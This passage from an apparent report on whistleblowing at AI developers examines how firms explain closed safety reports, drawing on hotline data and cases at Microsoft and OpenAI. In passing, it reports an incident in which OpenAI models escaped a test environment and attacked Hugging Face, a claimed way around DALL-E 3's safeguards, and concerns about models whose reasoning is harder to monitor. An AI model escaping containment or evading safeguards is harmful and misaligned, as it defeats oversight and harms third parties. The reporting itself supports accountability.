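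More recent hotline figures from NAVEX, which also supplied the data for Stubben and Welch, have the same gap. No chapter in its 2026 benchmark report is about what companies tell people at closure. NAVEX's customers substantiated 44% of reports in 2025, slightly below the record set the year before (NAVEX). The median time to close a case at North American organisations rose from 19 days to 26 (NAVEX). The median for European organisations was 69 days in 2024, according to a press release on Mondaq, though closure times outside North America fell in 2025.

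By these standards the invented developer did fairly well, closing the 40-task report in 25 days, so a board that tracked only speed would have no reason to look at the notice. The substantiation rate deserves more attention. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt found that explanations help most after an unfavourable outcome, and if companies fail to substantiate more than half of all reports, most reporters get an answer they probably did not want.

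In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, Keating (2026) attributes the high level of anonymous reporting to fear of retaliation. That is plausible, but hotline data show whether employees gave their names, not why they withheld them.

### The missing evidence from AI companies

No AI developer appears to have published a survey of whether its staff know about its internal channels or trust them. AIWI believes that many employees learn too late that a system exists, but gives no figures. It also warned in January 2026 that well-informed insiders might avoid OpenAI's channel because they doubt that it is independent or that its promises are enforceable. This prediction is reasonable and comes from people who advise insiders, but it remains untested.

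The British advice-line data provide little evidence about AI researchers, because only 1.2% of the 1,000 callers worked in science or technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff are a closer match, since many of their disputes are about technical judgement, but only nine users of its dissent program answered the 2014 survey. AI researchers probably care more about specific reasons than King's students did, because they can often check a claim about a log or a test score. For the same reason, a vague or mistaken explanation may do more damage with them than with other employees.

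A developer could start with an anonymous survey asking all its staff whether they know how to file a report and whether they would expect a proper answer. The survey would reach people who have never used the reporting channel, including those who decided against reporting.

Measuring the effect of reasons is harder. Suppose fuller notices raised the share of reporters who would use the channel again from 50% to 70%. A developer would need about 90 reporters for each kind of notice to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take about 15 years at a dozen safety reports a year. NAVEX could measure the effect much sooner, since its 2025 data cover 2.37 million reports, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *Whistleblowing* (2026). It would have to ask its customers to record whether each closure notice gave reasons, then check which reporters came back and what they did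 next.

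## Disputes at AI developers over unexplained decisions

No well-known dispute clearly shows an AI developer closing a formal safety report without giving reasons. The public cases involve emails to executives, internal posts, resignations and firings, and in some the company gave a reason that the employee found inadequate. Still, they come closest to showing how insiders at these companies react to a decision they consider wrong or cannot understand.

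A disputed firing needs to be treated separately from the whistleblower's report, because a company that handles the report properly can still handle the firing badly. A researcher who reports a shortened test might get a full answer about it and still be fired without explanation.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested AI image tools outside his normal duties. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. Jones says OpenAI did not reply, so he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw the model.

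According to Jones, his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would email him its justification. He deleted it, and in January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general that he had never received the justification. Microsoft's order was an unexplained decision, though it concerned a public post and not a safety report.

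Jones was also pursuing a second problem inside the company. Copilot Designer sometimes produced violent or sexual images from harmless prompts. The prompt "car accident", for example, could return a sexualised picture of a woman. He reported images to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, wrote an internal post and met the product's managers. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and later to add warnings and give the Android app a mature rating, but by his account the company did none of these things.

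Jones told CNBC that managers did give him some explanation, saying the team was dealing only with the worst problems because it lacked the resources to investigate them all. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board. He asked the board for an independent review of how the company handles reports of AI incidents.

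Microsoft, by contrast, said that it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones so that it could test his concerns properly, and that his technique did not get past the filters in its own image products. OpenAI said it had investigated his DALL-E report as soon as it arrived on 1 December 2023 and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. If so, OpenAI had a reason to take no action and could have told Jones in one sentence. He could then have rerun his test and either dropped the matter or replied with evidence. It is unclear whether anyone told him before the companies told the press.

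Better explanations might have prevented the LinkedIn letter, but probably not the letters of March 2024. By then Jones knew roughly why Microsoft had kept the product available, and he thought the decision was wrong. Microsoft blocked several of his example prompts within days of CNBC's report, so publicity achieved part of what three months of internal reports had not. Other employees may conclude that going public works better than reporting internally, however well their company explains its decisions.

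### A warning to OpenAI's executives

Two OpenAI employees raised a concern that looks more like the 40-task report. According to a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, they told top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

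In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

The employees had raised a question of fact (how much monitoring there was) and a question of judgement (whether that was acceptable for models this capable). Judging by the Times's account, the executives answered neither. They explained why they wanted to go quickly, and that may well have been their real reason, but they didn't explain why they thought the monitoring was good enough.

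The Times does not describe the emails as a formal report or mention the compliance team, so the case is a rejected warning rather than a documented closure. The warning also came true. Executives at a large developer presumably receive many warnings about testing, and journalists are much less likely to hear about those that turned out to be wrong.

The reply has since become important politically and possibly legally. In a letter to OpenAI, twenty House Democrats complained that the company had not mentioned the employees' warnings when it answered their earlier questions about the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that the company put rapid development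 ahead of safety. An email from executives about release dates could help the state argue this.

### The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined it. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe.

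The three had raised concerns inside the company. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes their worry about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, which lets people check it, and some of the new designs would write out less of it. Balesni posted a link to a proposal against such designs in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist. He also discussed a later proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak objected internally that METR would not get enough access.

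In its written policy, OpenAI asks staff to start by raising safety questions in discussions like these. None of the three has publicly described filing a formal report or receiving a closure notice, so their case is not evidence of how OpenAI closes reports.

The firings followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. All three deny being the source of the article, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information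 to The Information.

The table draws on the Journal's article, the researchers' letter and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

| Researcher | Ground OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
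| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | As for Korbak |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

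The researchers therefore received some grounds, at least orally, but they complain that these were too vague to answer or did not fit what had happened.

### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's account

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They wrote that rumours were circulating in the company, including allegations about a shared board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond. They also argued that unclear grounds for dismissal were frightening their former colleagues. If conduct that was normal one month could get someone fired the next, everybody would have to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

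OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. In a note of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, that critical debate happens there every day, and that the company would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed that the industry should keep advanced models monitorable. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations.

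Outsiders cannot test either account. The company explained its silence by saying that it usually keeps individual employment matters private. This is a fair reason for not telling the public or other staff what three named people did. There may be other reasons, since a detailed statement could expose a witness, help an undiscovered leaker or lead to a defamation claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely sympathised with the researchers, accepted that a company with good grounds might find it legally, ethically and practically difficult to share them.

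Privacy is a much weaker reason for not telling the researchers themselves. OpenAI could have given each of them a private letter identifying the rule, the date and the conduct. It has not said publicly whether it told them about the further breach of trust mentioned in its note.

If the claim about the memo was one of OpenAI's grounds for the firings, the researchers should have had a chance to answer it before the company decided. They may have had an innocent explanation, or somebody else may have shared the memo. If the claim was only office gossip, OpenAI had no need to put it to anyone, though it could have told staff that the rumour was false.

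### Competing explanations for the firings

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The circumstances give his theory some support, since all three fired researchers were outspoken about safety, two had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company, and OpenAI removed them on the same day.

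But many of their colleagues were outspoken too. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for slower AI development that Wang had helped to inspire, and there is no sign that the company fired most of them. Open criticism alone therefore does not explain why OpenAI chose these three. Their contact with outsiders during a leak inquiry is a better explanation. They may have broken the rules, the investigators may have made an honest mistake, or managers may have been quicker to suspect people they found troublesome.

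The disappearing messages are hard to interpret for the same reason. An investigator may see deleted chats with a suspected leaker as concealment, and can no longer check what they contained. Korbak calls using disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both could be right, and OpenAI may then have fired people without being able to prove them guilty or clear them. Balesni raised a similar possibility when he said that part of him wished the firing were only a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

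American employment law does little to settle the matter, since most American technology workers are employed at will. In Britain, an employee with enough service can demand written reasons for being fired, and the employer has 14 days to provide them. If one of the three sued in California and showed that a protected report had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to explain its decision in detail, because it would need to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. However, it is unclear whether California's whistleblower laws cover what an employee tells a private evaluator such as METR.

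### What happened after the firings

When the news first broke, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. He led the twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

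The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. No reply appears to be public. The signatories were then in the House minority, so they could ask for answers but not compel them. That changes in January, when the new Democratic majority gains the power to issue subpoenas.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as a pretext to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the agreements and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

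Apollo Research, one of the assessors, disclosed that it can't publish information from its discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee can therefore alert an assessor to a problem but cannot count on the public hearing about it. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell assessors what is really going on.

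### Two resignations and the Axios report

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). In the posts, which appear in Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon does not mention a formal report or complain that Anthropic withheld its reasons.

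Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Coxon knew this argument and rejected it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A closure notice could hardly have settled a disagreement about whether the company should do its main work at all.

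David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years and called the company's safety culture broken in an essay for The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear and should learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Robinson wrote that he felt obliged to stay and fight for change but found this next to impossible because the company was moving so fast. The summary mentions neither a formal report by Robinson nor a failure to give him reasons. OpenAI had said in September that it was slowing some development and strengthening security in research and testing.

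The broadest but vaguest evidence of unease comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. The report does not identify a formal complaint that either company had closed.

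OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed for more security work. Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

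### Why closed reports rarely become public

Unexplained closures could be common at AI developers without the public knowing, because normally only the whistleblower and a few colleagues see a closure notice. A whistleblower who published one would probably reveal their identity and might break a confidentiality agreement. A notice that says little more than "no further action" also makes a poor news story, and the whistleblower would have to admit that they did not know whether the company had done anything wrong.

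Employees may also believe they are not allowed to talk. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Even an unenforceable agreement can keep employees quiet if they can't afford a lawyer to tell them it is unenforceable.

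Authorities might not see the files either. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, even the state's attorney general had obtained few internal records before suing.

The visible cases therefore over-represent people who were willing to lose their jobs or had already lost them, and concerns that a later disaster made newsworthy. They leave out anyone who received a bad explanation, dropped the matter and went back to work.

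### Trust and the decision to go outside

Several of these people went outside their companies even though they knew the reasons for the companies' decisions. Jones had heard about the shortage of resources, the two OpenAI employees had heard about the release schedule, and Coxon could explain Anthropic's reasoning in some detail. Their cases give little support to the idea that a better-written notice would have kept them quiet. The two OpenAI employees probably spoke to a newspaper more because of the attack on Hugging Face than because of anything in the executives' reply.

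The firings are stronger evidence about trust, because the vagueness affects people who were never under investigation. If a company refers only to sensitive information and a breach of trust, without naming the rule that somebody broke, the remaining staff don't know exactly what to avoid, and cautious employees may avoid even permitted conversations with an outside assessor. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from one side of a dispute, but it is what one would expect after such a vague explanation.

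More than two dozen sources still spoke to Axios the following month. The firings may have frightened fewer people than Korbak thinks, or they may have made talking anonymously to reporters seem safer than sending signed messages to colleagues. The sources may also have become more alarmed by the models.

An earlier firing suggests what a specific reason can achieve. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him the leak was a planning document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. He called this a pretext for punishing him for warning the board about security, and thezvi thought the explanation made OpenAI look worse. But it let people argue about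 whether sharing the document deserved a firing, whereas in the 2026 dispute they were still arguing about what the three researchers involved had done.
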